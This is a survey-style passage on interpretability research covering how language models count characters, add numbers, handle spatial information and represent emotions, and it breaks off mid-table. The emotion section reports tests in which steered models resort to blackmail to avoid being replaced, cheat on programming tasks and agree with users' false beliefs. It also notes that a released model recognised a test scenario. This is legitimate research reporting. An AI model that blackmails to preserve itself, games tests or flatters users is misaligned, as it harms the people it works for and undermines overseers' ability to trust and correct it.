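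Position is less of a problem here than with the apples. The character count restarts at every line break, and tokens differ in length, so neither the position in the document nor the number of tokens in the line gives that count. A linear probe after the model's first layers predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985.

A linear fit can be good even if the model stores the count along a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activity for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie on a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation among them. Ten learned features divide the curve into overlapping stretches, with one active between about 35 and 55 characters and the next between about 45 and 65. The stretches get wider as the count rises. The researchers compare the features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular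 spot.

On a straight line, 150 counts would either lie too close together to tell apart or need vectors of very different lengths. The curve bends through several dimensions, so the counts stay distinct with vectors of similar length. It also lets the model compare two quantities by rotating one against the other.

Gurnee and colleagues traced how the model calculates the number of characters since the last line break. Attention heads in the first layer roughly estimate this count from the number of tokens since the break, at about four characters per token, and correct the estimate for long or short tokens. Five of these heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and heads in the second layer refine the estimate.

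Other heads then compare the count with the line width, which the model stores on a similar curve at earlier line breaks. Each of these heads rotates the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A count of 45 might line up with a width of 50. The head therefore attends strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full. A single head responds about equally to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets can together distinguish them. Late in the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary between "fits" and "doesn't fit" predicts the line breaks fairly well, with an AUC of 0.91.

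The causal tests were more successful than those on repeated words. Ablating the dimensions that hold the count made the model's predictions much worse where a line break came next and had little effect elsewhere. The researchers also changed the count in the aluminum prompt without changing the text. They replaced the activity x with

x − μ(42) + μ(c)

where μ(c) is the average activity for a count of c. Varying c changed whether the model predicted a line break, and it was enough to make the change within the six dimensions. This is the kind of evidence that the study of repeated apples lacks: the intervention targets a particular count and changes the behaviour that should depend on it.

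Studying the mechanism also led the researchers to an error that nobody would predict from what people find difficult. Some of the counting heads, which normally attend to the previous line break, also attend to the characters "@@". These mark the start of a section in files that list changes to code, where a count might need to begin again. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction of a new one, which originally had a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 other two-character strings had only a moderate effect.

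Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the mechanism is so clear because line-breaking is natural for a language model. They note that even tiny models can do it, and they advise studying tasks that are natural for models before tasks that seem natural to researchers. Training text contains vast numbers of wrapped lines, and counting characters correctly helps a model predict where each one breaks. The text probably contains far fewer sentences that state how many i's a word has.

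### Open models and other quantities

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outsiders can't repeat the work on it. The Russian company T-Tech ran the same task on open models at a width of 150 characters. Its paper, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), reports how well a probe recovers the character count at the best layer and how often the model predicts a line break where one belongs. Ranges in the table cover several sizes of the same model.

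| Model | Best probe R² | Correct line breaks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.36 | 12–20% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.49 | 64–75% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.72 | 64% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.74 | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.85 | 63% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.87 | 78% |

The largest GPT-2 did far worse than the much smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suggests that training data, especially the amount of wrapped text in it, matters more than size. The probe scores match performance only loosely. The two Pythia models encode the count about equally well by this measure, yet the larger gets nearly twice as many line breaks right.

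In the better models, the averages for successive counts again formed a spiral. It made about one full turn every 155 characters, close to the 150-character line width, so its exact shape may depend partly on the texts the researchers used. Their tests were also only correlational.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, added causal tests on Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating the three main dimensions of the spiral made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while ablating three random dimensions had almost no effect. The researchers then trained the model to make its spiral more regular, without showing it the correct line breaks. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the correct breaks. But copying only the improved spiral into the original model reduced the error to just 12.9, so the training must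 also have improved something else.

A related mechanism appears when a model has to stop at a set length. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences with a fixed number of words and a specified last word. They found a group of components that compares the current position with the target length and estimates how much is left. This group has the same geometric pattern as the line-breaking mechanism and also operates in other tasks, including some where the model must infer the target length from context.

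The pattern doesn't extend to every ordered quantity. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in three open models. For the column number in a table, one dimension held more than 90 percent of the variation among the averages. Indentation in computer code needed two or three dimensions. The size of a number, measured by its order of magnitude, needed four or five, and the averages followed no clear order. To a person, a number's size would seem much more obvious to encode than a token's column in a table.

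Bassi and Tomar's result for nested brackets is weaker than it first appears. One dimension again accounted for most of the variation, but the averages for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, so that dimension may mainly separate depth zero from everything else. The probe was right 99 percent of the time on its training data but only 53 to 57 percent on new data. When they altered the dimensions they had found, they measured the effect on their probes rather than on the models' output, so they did not test whether the models use what they encode.

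These quantities also don't seem to share a general representation of order. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) examined several kinds of ordered words in a pretrained model. Each kind had its own set of dimensions, and adjectives of size, from tiny to gigantic, formed the neatest line.

### Correct sums by an unfamiliar route

A correct answer can mislead people about what is inside a model as much as a wrong one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two paths at once instead of working through the digits from right to left. One path uses the approximate sizes of the numbers to estimate a total near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

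When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it gave the method that children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This method is correct, but the researchers found no sign of it in the calculation they traced. The model learned to describe addition from texts in which people explain it, but learned to add by predicting the numbers that follow sums. Nothing in that training requires the description to match the calculation, so asking a model how it solved a problem is no substitute for examining it. The model's unfamiliar method is still real addition, unless one accepts the mechanistic chauvinism discussed earlier.

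Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found another unfamiliar method in three mid-sized models. These models represent a number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a direction that grows with the number and several circles that the number goes around at different speeds. To add two numbers, they combine the angles, which the researchers call the Clock algorithm. On a circle with period T, the number a has the angle 360° × a/T. The same sum shows how this works:

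| Circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Combined angle | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | 5 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and can combine two angles α and β by multiplication and subtraction:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

The period-100 circle gives the last two digits, so an exact reading of it would be enough. But neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, and a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The period-10 circle gives only the last digit, but its neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart, so it can correct that digit.

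Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal digits are periodic, like trigonometric functions, with periods of 10, 100 and so on, even though trigonometry and arithmetic seem very different at school. They suggest that models use circles because this is more accurate than adding two lengths, which is also why people write digits instead of using a slide rule. In a preliminary test on one of the models, GPT-J, they estimated that addition along a single line would be considerably less accurate because the model's linear representation of numbers is noisy.

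Todd and colleagues build on earlier work showing that Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes four months after June using the same circles it uses for ordinary addition, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. It treats June as 6, adds 4 to get 10, and converts the result to October. A person might expect it to use a circle with twelve positions, since months repeat every twelve.

Llama-3.1-8B answered every such question correctly when the total was 12 or less, but its accuracy was only 36.3 percent over all totals up to 96. Training it on correct answers with totals up to 24 raised this to 71.9 percent and also sharpened the base-10 circles. Training it only to sharpen the circles for the starting month and the number of months to add, without any correct answers, raised accuracy to 73.3 percent. As with line-breaking, copying the sharpened circles into the original model raised accuracy only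 slightly, to 37.3 percent. Copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most reproduced most of the improvement. The circles are a real part of the mechanism, but most of what had to change for the model to get the month right was outside them.

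## What models encode when they fail at spatial and visual tasks

AI models often fail at spatial questions that a young child can usually answer, such as which of two mugs is on the left. Misread images caused nearly three quarters of the errors on Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues' test of simple tasks. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reported that leading models did poorly on a set of visual tests that a five-year-old can solve. Although the title calls the models blind, the study attributed their failures to the language part of the models, which did not turn visual information into correct answers.

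Most vision-language models have a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into patches and converts each one into a vector. The projector converts these vectors into a form that the language model can process alongside the tokens of the question. The encoder may fail to capture the information needed to answer the question, a later step may lose it, or it may reach the end of the network without affecting the answer.

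### Counting repeated actions

In *RepProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) tested whether video models that miscount repeated actions still encode the count. They cut exercise videos into more than 32,000 clips with 1 to 20 complete repetitions each, and generated 10,000 simpler clips, such as a disc flashing a set number of times. Seven general-purpose models did badly at high counts. A specialist program for counting repetitions stayed fairly accurate on the exercise clips, so those clips contain the information needed to count.

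For the two best general models, the researchers recorded the residual stream after the last layer at the end of the prompt, which is the vector the model uses to produce the first token of its answer. They trained a linear probe on 1,000 labelled clips to predict the count from this vector, then tested it on other clips. For the exercise videos, the test clips came from different recordings. The table shows how often the model's answer and the probe's prediction were each within one of the true count.

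| Model | Clips | Repetitions | Model's answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 | Exercise | 1–6 | 56.0% | 68.0% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | Exercise | 14–20 | 19.4% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | Exercise | 1–6 | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | Exercise | 14–20 | 4.7% | 39.4% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | Generated | 1–6 | 53.8% | 92.3% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | Generated | 14–20 | 0.0% | 91.3% |

The output step that turns this vector into token scores is also linear, apart from a rescaling, so the model could have produced the probe's answers with different output weights. But on exercise clips, even the probe got the exact number right only about a quarter of the time, roughly twice as often as Cosmos-Reason2.

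The models' answers clustered on a few numbers. Ten made up 13.7 percent of them and twelve 7.6 percent, although each number from 1 to 20 was correct about equally often. Qwen3-VL's average error on these clips was 7.9, whereas always answering ten would have given 5.0. To remove any handicap for two-digit numbers, Khoshnoodi and Bargal also compared the probabilities of the words "one" to "twenty", each of which is a single token. Qwen3-VL then favoured "fifteen" and Cosmos-Reason2 "eighteen", whatever the true count. How often the models gave a number in their free answers correlated with how common its word is in text, but only at 0.41, and "eighteen" is not a common word. Khoshnoodi and Bargal leave open why the models favour particular numbers.

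Longer exercise clips tend to contain more repetitions, so a probe could do well by reading duration. With duration controlled for, the Cosmos-Reason2 probe's estimates still correlated with the true count at 0.71, compared with 0.33 for the model's answers. The generated clips all last four seconds, which removes this shortcut, but at the study's settings the models receive only about 16 frames of each clip. Each flash needs at least two frames, one with the disc and one without, so the frames can't properly show more than eight flashes. A probe that gets 91 percent of the clips with 14 to 20 flashes nearly right may have learned the distinctive pattern that each flash rate leaves in 16 evenly spaced frames. The probe also did much better than the model's answers on low counts, which don't have this problem. The study includes no causal intervention, so it doesn't show what the model does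 with the information.

### Vision-language models and their own encoders

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared vision-language models with the encoders inside them. In one task, the model sees a picture with a marked point and a second picture with four labelled points, and has to say which of the four matches. To test the encoder alone, the researchers compared its vector for the marked point with its vectors for the four candidates and chose the most similar. This took no training. (They did train a small readout for judging which of two objects is closer to the camera.) These are the results for DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images alone:

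| Task | Guessing | Encoder | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point in the same scene | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match parts of similar objects | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Which object is closer | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match an art style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |

The full models tended to choose the same letters with and without the image. To find where they failed to use the visual information, Fu and colleagues repeated the encoder test on the vectors inside the projector and the language model. The test worked about as well as before through most of the network, with some sharp drops in the final layer. Adding trained vectors to the prompt helped only slightly, so poor wording was not the main problem. They then trained the encoder, the projector or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same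 number of weights each time. On most tasks, training the language model helped most, and its attention to the marked points increased. Fu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the language model's use of visual information.

The comparison puts the full models at a slight disadvantage. In the matching tasks, the researchers specify which points the encoder test compares and how, while the full model has to find the labelled points itself. This extra step is an auxiliary demand in Millière and Rathkopf's sense, and the increased attention after training suggests that it was a large part of the difficulty. The results also don't show that encoders are good enough for every task. With InternVL, when a task could not easily be solved from the encoder's own vectors, the full model couldn't solve it either.

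Later studies have found the same gap on other tasks. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) asked models to copy out a grid of coloured cells. Their accuracy fell sharply as the grid grew, but a small readout trained on the encoder's output stayed accurate on much larger grids. *Sophon* (2026) reports probe accuracies of 83 to 85 percent for direction in five encoders and found that the signal was still present at the position where the model answers.

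*VLMs Need Words* (2026) suggests one reason for the gap. Models compared things with names much better than things without names, although probes found enough information to compare them in both cases. Teaching the models arbitrary names for new shapes closed much of the gap. A person can match two odd shapes by looking from one to the other, so would not expect a name to matter.

Another colour task shows more clearly how much information the encoder supplies. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested people and models on counting the blocks of each colour in a small 3D object. Of 30 people, 28 got every colour right on the object they saw, while the best of 16 models did so for 7.2 percent of objects. A probe at the input to the language model in Qwen3.5-27B recovered all the counts for 65.0 percent of objects, compared with 3.0 percent for the model's answers.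 Unlike the model, the probe had been trained on 800 labelled objects. Training the language model on the same 800, with the encoder unchanged, raised its accuracy to 68.6 percent, so it could evidently learn to use the information. For the remaining third of objects, the counts may be missing from the encoder's output or may just take more training to extract.

### When the information is missing

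A few studies do find spatial information missing from the encoder's output. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) showed models coloured squares in a line and patched the encoder's output to reverse the order of the squares. If that output encodes the order, the answer should change to the colour at the opposite end. It often did when the squares were side by side, but when they were stacked vertically, patching Gemma's encoder output left the answer unchanged. The study concludes that this output lacks the vertical order. Few people would guess that a model could encode left-to-right order but not top-to-bottom order.

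Information about position can also disappear in the encoder and reappear in the language model. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained classifiers to predict where in the picture each patch came from. In both encoders it tested, position was readable in early layers but mostly gone by the last. It was readable again inside the language model, most clearly around layer 12 in LLaVA-7B and layer 7 in InternVL3.5-8B. The patches arrive in a fixed order, row by row, and the vectors for the four corners remain distinctive, so the language model can apparently infer where each row ends. Probing only the encoder's output would have suggested that the model had lost this information for good.

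Pooling, which compresses many vectors into one, can remove information more permanently. CLIP, a widely used system for matching pictures and captions, reduces each caption to a single vector. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) changed one spatial relation in a caption, such as "on" to "beneath", and tested whether a probe trained on unaltered captions would identify the new relation. The probe succeeded about 99 percent of the time at the relation word, but only 13 percent of the time from the vector for the whole caption. Guessing among the 16 relations would give 6 percent, and a probe that saw only how often each word occurred reached 43 percent. Most of the captions had several sentences. When CLIP received only the edited sentence, accuracy improved but was still lower than with word counts. Anything that uses only the pooled vector therefore has much less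 information than the caption contained.

Image encoders can keep a distinction that the matching procedure misses. In *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026), encoders scored at chance at matching a caption about left or right to a photograph or its mirror image, but their detailed features still showed which side the object was on.

Models struggle to judge how far an object is rotated, even though their image encoders can retain this information. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) recovered orientation from the encoders to within 3 degrees, contradicting several researchers' suggestion that encoders such as CLIP discard it. The information was spread over tens of thousands of features, which may make it hard for the language model to use, though the study did not establish this. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still attributes part of the weakness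 to the choice of encoder, and part to the common practice of flattening the image into a one-dimensional sequence.

### Maps learned from text

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models the names of tens of thousands of places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. For places around the world, the best probes explained about 90 percent of the variation. People learn where places are from maps and travel, so they might expect a model trained only on text to have little sense of geography. The probes did much worse on locations within New York City.

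A probe could do well on the world map by learning only which country each name belongs to and where that country is. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole countries or US states when they trained the probes. Predictions for the missing regions were much less accurate, but tended to lie in the right direction relative to other places. The researchers took this as weak evidence that the models have their own map, which the probe learns to convert into human coordinates.

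*More than Correlation* (2023) asked whether models use such maps. It found similar coordinates in DeBERTa-v2, an older and smaller model, although that model's map put China and Japan close together. Altering the spatial representations changed the model's word predictions and its performance on a task that requires geography. This is some evidence that the model uses the map, but damaging a network's activity can harm its performance for many reasons. A stricter test would move a single city on the internal map and check whether the model's answers about that city's distance and direction changed to match. In the line-break experiment described earlier, the representation of character counts passed a test of this kind.

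### Good directions from an incoherent map

A model that accurately encodes locations and uses them may still lack a coherent map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models almost always produced legal turns, and a probe could identify the current intersection from their activity more than 90 percent of the time. By both tests, the models seemed to have learned the street map.

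The researchers then tested whether the models followed two rules that hold on a real map. Routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination, must allow exactly the same continuations, and routes that reach different intersections must differ in at least one. Models trained on the shortest routes usually failed both tests. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the models' directions, it contained streets that don't exist, some crossing over others at impossible angles. Forcing a detour at about 1 percent of turns lowered the share of successful journeys from nearly 100 percent to about two thirds.

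Models trained on random journeys did much better on these tests and handled detours. A likely reason is that efficient routes rarely show what happens after a wrong turn, so a model can predict them well without learning how all the streets connect. A person who gave faultless directions would almost certainly know the street layout, but good directions were only weak evidence that these models had learned it.

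In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a model can easily learn next. They trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, which it did very accurately, and then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the forces on those planets. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need few examples, but this one generalised poorly. The formulas that best described its predictions differed from Newton's law and varied with the sample of solar systems.

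Their general method, the inductive bias probe, trains a model on many small artificial tasks whose answers depend only on the true state of the world. It then measures whether the model gives similar answers for inputs with the same state and different answers for inputs with different states. A model trained on the board game Othello tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, even when the pieces were arranged differently. This makes sense because the model had learned by predicting legal moves. The method tests what a model readily uses to learn new tasks, but a model may encode other information too. Kenneth Li and colleagues had earlier read whole boards from the activity of an Othello model and changed its moves by editing the boards encoded there.

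The colour-counting study found that a current vision-language model, Qwen3.5-27B, answered inconsistently. After training, it gave all the counts correctly for 68.6 percent of objects but named the most common colours correctly only 35.0 percent of the time. Accuracy on the second question rose to 74.2 percent when the model was given its own counts as text. It was right only 40.8 percent of the time from the images, even on objects it had counted perfectly.

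### How often each failure occurs

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how many errors come from information the model encoded but didn't use. They asked two models, LLaVA and Qwen, with about 7 billion weights each, about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. When a model was wrong, they used a probe to check whether its visual tokens contained evidence of both the object and the right answer. The probe found both in 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen's.

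Probes make mistakes, so the researchers also calculated a minimum. If u is the true share of errors with unused evidence, then

u ≥ 1 − P(probe finds nothing) / P(probe finds nothing after noise is added)

The probe found no evidence in 15.6 percent of LLaVA's errors. It missed evidence in some of those cases, and it may have reported evidence in other cases where there was none. To correct for these false positives, the researchers needed to know how often the probe finds no evidence when there is none. They substituted its rate on images with noise over the object, which they assume is lower than the true rate because some evidence survives the noise. With this correction, they estimate that LLaVA encoded the evidence in at least 77.5 percent of its errors and Qwen in at least 61.0 percent.

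Increasing the models' attention to the right object corrected 25.2 percent of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12 percent of the others. The difference supports the diagnosis, but three quarters of the supposedly fixable errors remained. No comparable estimate appears to exist for errors about spatial relations. Unused information is the more common finding in the studies above, but researchers tend to look for it in tasks where they already expect the encoder to do well. An inconsistent world model may produce no errors until someone asks an unusual question, so counting errors would underestimate how common such models are.

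An investigator would need several tests to tell the three causes apart:

| Test | Information missing | Information unused | Inconsistent world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible probes on the encoder and later layers | Fail throughout | Succeed | Succeed for separate facts |
| Training only the language model | Helps little | Helps a lot | Helps with the trained question more than related ones |
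| Questions whose answers must agree | Wrong or guessed | Often wrong | Answers contradict each other |

These patterns can overlap, so interventions are also needed. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses "spatial IDs", patterns that attach an object's location to the word for it. If an ID is wrong and the answer matches it, the language model has probably reasoned correctly from bad information. Masking parts of the image can then help show whether the error arose in the encoder or in the step that attaches the ID. If answers don't depend on whether the ID is correct, the problem probably lies in later layers. In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, Wang and Xu (2026) patched location directions into ten models and found that the directions affected the answer only from the middle layers on. In most of the models, asking for step-by-step reasoning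 in text suppressed the directions' immediate effect, while prompts that referred to the image preserved it.

*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) describes two further checks. The first is to correct the model's general bias towards certain answers. If this closes the gap between the probe's results and the model's answers, there is no reason to suspect a deeper failure. The second is to run the probe with the image removed. If the probe still succeeds, it is decoding the model's prior about what the image contains.

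## Internal representations of emotion

People have two opposite expectations about emotion in language models. One is that a system without a body or anything to lose has no use for concepts such as fear and can only repeat the words. The other is that a chatbot that sounds delighted or frustrated must have emotional states much like a person's. In humans, the concept of fear, fearful behaviour and the feeling of fear usually occur together, so people with either expectation tend to assume that a model must have all three or none.

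Training on text favors internal representations that distinguish between emotions. An angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one. A model that encodes these differences will predict the next words more accurately, whether or not it feels anything.

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, recounts that in 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a network only to predict the next byte of text, and it developed a single "sentiment neuron" that influenced what it wrote. In 2023 Tigges and colleagues found that transformers encode sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text is, along one direction in the residual stream. But sentiment is a coarse distinction, because terror and boredom are both negative and lead people to write and do very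 different things.

### From stories to emotion vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for much finer distinctions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had the model write twelve short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in total. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so a story about fear had to convey it through actions, body language, dialogue and circumstances.

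The researchers then ran the stories through the model and recorded the residual stream from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. They averaged over tokens and stories to get one vector u for each emotion. Most of u has nothing to do with emotion, because all the stories are short English fiction. To remove what the vectors share, they subtracted ū, the average of u over all 171 emotions, which leaves d = u − ū.

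Other confounds can survive the subtraction. To reduce them, the researchers recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral dialogues and found its principal components, the directions along which that activity varies most. They took enough components p₁, p₂ and so on to account for half the variation, and removed the part of d that lies along them:

v = d − Σ (d·pₖ) pₖ

The result, v, is the emotion vector. The more a token's activity points along the vector for "afraid", the more active that vector is at the token. Most of the findings come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

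The vectors were also active on emotional passages in a large collection of other documents, which suggests that they reflect more than the habits of the stories they came from, which the model wrote to order. In a further test, a user mentions taking Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in overdose, and the wording stays almost the same while the dose varies from safe to dangerous. In one version of the message, the user feels great, has no more pain and asks for help getting more Tylenol. The vector for "terrified" was more active in the later layers when the dose was 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, especially just before the model's reply. The user expresses no fear at either dose, and the digits 1 and 8 have no emotional tone of their own, so the model must have combined the number with the rest of the message.

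### Preferences and bad behaviour

These tests concern encoding. To test whether the model uses the vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote descriptions of 64 activities and asked the model to choose between the two activities in every possible pair, presented in both orders. They converted the 4,032 choices into scores using Elo, a chess rating system, so activities chosen more often generally scored higher. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities tended to score higher when the "blissful" vector was more active on their descriptions (r = 0.71), and lower when the "hostile" vector was more active (r = −0.74).

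The researchers then steered the model on half of the activities by adding an emotion vector while it processed them. Adding the "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, these shifts would change an activity's chance of beating an equally rated one from 50 percent to about 77 percent with "blissful" and 15 percent with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, a vector's correlation with the original preferences strongly predicted the effect of steering with it (r = 0.85). The interventions were strong, with each added vector half the typical length of the residual stream vector at that layer.

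Much weaker steering also changed how the model behaved in tests of misconduct. In one test, the model plays an email assistant that learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The table shows how often the model resorted to blackmail when researchers added or subtracted vectors a twentieth as long as the residual stream.

| Vector | Subtracted | No steering | Added |
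|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |

These figures come from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the released version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. In programming tasks that nobody could solve honestly, changing the steering from strongly against the "desperate" vector to strongly towards it raised the rate of cheating from about 5 to about 70 percent. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vectors made the model more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, and subtracting them made it harsher.

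Only some of the effects match common sense about people. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so a negative mood is not enough to cause it. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model then voiced fewer moral doubts. Moderate anger also increased blackmail, but extreme anger led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which left it with no leverage.

Steering could work partly by making emotional words likelier and letting the rest of the text follow from them, but this can't fully explain its effects in Claude. When the added "desperate" vector led Claude to cheat on a programming task, its written reasoning showed no visible sign of emotion. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, propose a similar mechanism for refusals in smaller models, where steering along emotional directions changes the probability of words such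 as "sorry" and "sure".

### Why researchers looked for emotions

It would be easy to conclude that emotions have a privileged place in the model, but Sofroniew and colleagues warn against this. Their method would extract many other kinds of concept, and they don't suggest that emotions are more strongly represented than, for example, hunger or physical soreness. They chose emotions because chatbots often express enthusiasm or concern and seldom claim to be hungry, which made emotions more likely to matter for the assistant's behaviour. What they found therefore can't show that emotions stand out among everything the model encodes, because they compared emotions only with each other. (How far interpretability research finds what people already have words for is a wider question, which a later section takes up.)

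The method also works for pain, a bodily concept. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) describes a study in which Tagliabue, Dung and Berg extracted a pain direction from each of 25 models in much the same way. In every model, the direction separated sentences about pain from matched sentences without it, with an AUC between 0.87 and 1.00. These models have no bodies, but they can acquire bodily concepts from what people write. The expectation that they would lack such concepts is based on how people acquire them.

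### Whose emotion, and for how long

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for lasting emotional states in a chatbot's activity and found instead that the emotion vectors follow whatever emotion is relevant to the current or next stretch of text. Lasting activity might be expected if a chatbot had emotional states like a person's, because a sad person usually stays sad for a while, even while reading a cheerful sentence.

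In one test, users described situations such as losing a job after fifteen years or ignoring chest pains, then asked what the model thought. The activity of emotion vectors at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly with their activity at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply (r = 0.11). Activity at the colon predicted the emotional tone of the reply better (r = 0.87) than activity at the end of the message did (r = 0.59). The "loving" vector became more active at the colon in every scenario, even when the user was complaining about the model.

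The vectors do depend on context. In another pair of prompts, a couple's marriage has been going either well or badly, and the rest of the message, about their anniversary party, is identical. In the early layers, the two prompts differed at the words "good" and "hard" and hardly at all afterwards. In the later layers, the difference in the "happy" vector was largest at a word in the shared sentence about the party. It was also pronounced just before the reply, where the model has to choose between celebrating and responding cautiously. The later layers also handled negation. When the user said they did *not* feel an emotion, its vector was active at the emotion word but had faded by the reply.

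Conversations raise the further problem of keeping speakers apart. The researchers had a model write dialogues in which the person and the AI each had a randomly chosen emotion. They then extracted separate vectors for each speaker's emotion during each speaker's turns. If the model had a special place for the assistant's feelings, the two vectors for the assistant's emotion should have resembled each other. They were nearly perpendicular. What mattered was whether the emotion belonged to whoever was speaking:

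| | During the user's turn | During the assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| **User's emotion** | Current-speaker vector | Other-speaker vector |
| **Assistant's emotion** | Other-speaker vector | Current-speaker vector |

The same directions represent the current speaker's fear, whether the speaker is the user or the assistant. Replacing the two speakers with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave almost the same vectors. The vectors from the original stories, which were about invented characters, also resembled the current-speaker vectors. The model seems to have learned one set of emotion concepts for characters in general and to apply it to the assistant as another character.

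A model can follow a character's emotions over a long text without keeping a representation of them active throughout. When a prompt described one person as calm and another as upset, and later mentioned one of them again, the representation of that person's emotion became active again in the later layers. Attention lets a transformer fetch information from any earlier position when it becomes useful. People can't reread their own past brain activity, which may be why their moods have to persist.

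The researchers also searched directly for a lasting emotional state. They wrote dialogues in which a character has a stated emotion but hides it or talks about something unrelated, and trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the model's activity during that character's turns. The classifier picked the correct emotion out of 15 in 39 to 83 percent of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7 percent by chance. But it responded weakly to ordinary documents, and the passages it responded to most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned peculiarities of the training dialogues.

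A persistent state may still exist despite this failure, in a form that a linear probe misses, as with the letters that Hiraoka and Inui could not read from token embeddings. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the state might be encoded nonlinearly or stored in the keys and values, the records of earlier tokens that attention uses. A future experiment could test the second possibility by editing those records at an emotional passage, leaving the current activity unchanged, and checking whether the tone of a much later reply changes.

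### The map of emotions in other models

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant they are, and their arousal, which is how intense or activated they are. Excitement is pleasant and high in arousal, serenity is pleasant and low in arousal, and terror is unpleasant and high in arousal. When Sofroniew and colleagues computed the principal components of their 171 emotion vectors, the most important component ordered the emotions much as people rank them by valence, and the next ordered them much as people rank them by arousal.

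The researchers didn't find this apparent match between model and mind particularly surprising, and expected a much simpler system to show a similar pattern. Hollowell tested that expectation in September 2026 while repeating the extraction on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model. The base version has been trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant. Hollowell used new stories generated by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and followed every published detail of the original method.

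Hollowell then averaged the stories' token embeddings for comparison. No layer has processed these embeddings, so a given token has the same one in every context. The table compares the results with those from layer 31, about two thirds of the way through the model.

| | Embeddings only | Layer 31 |
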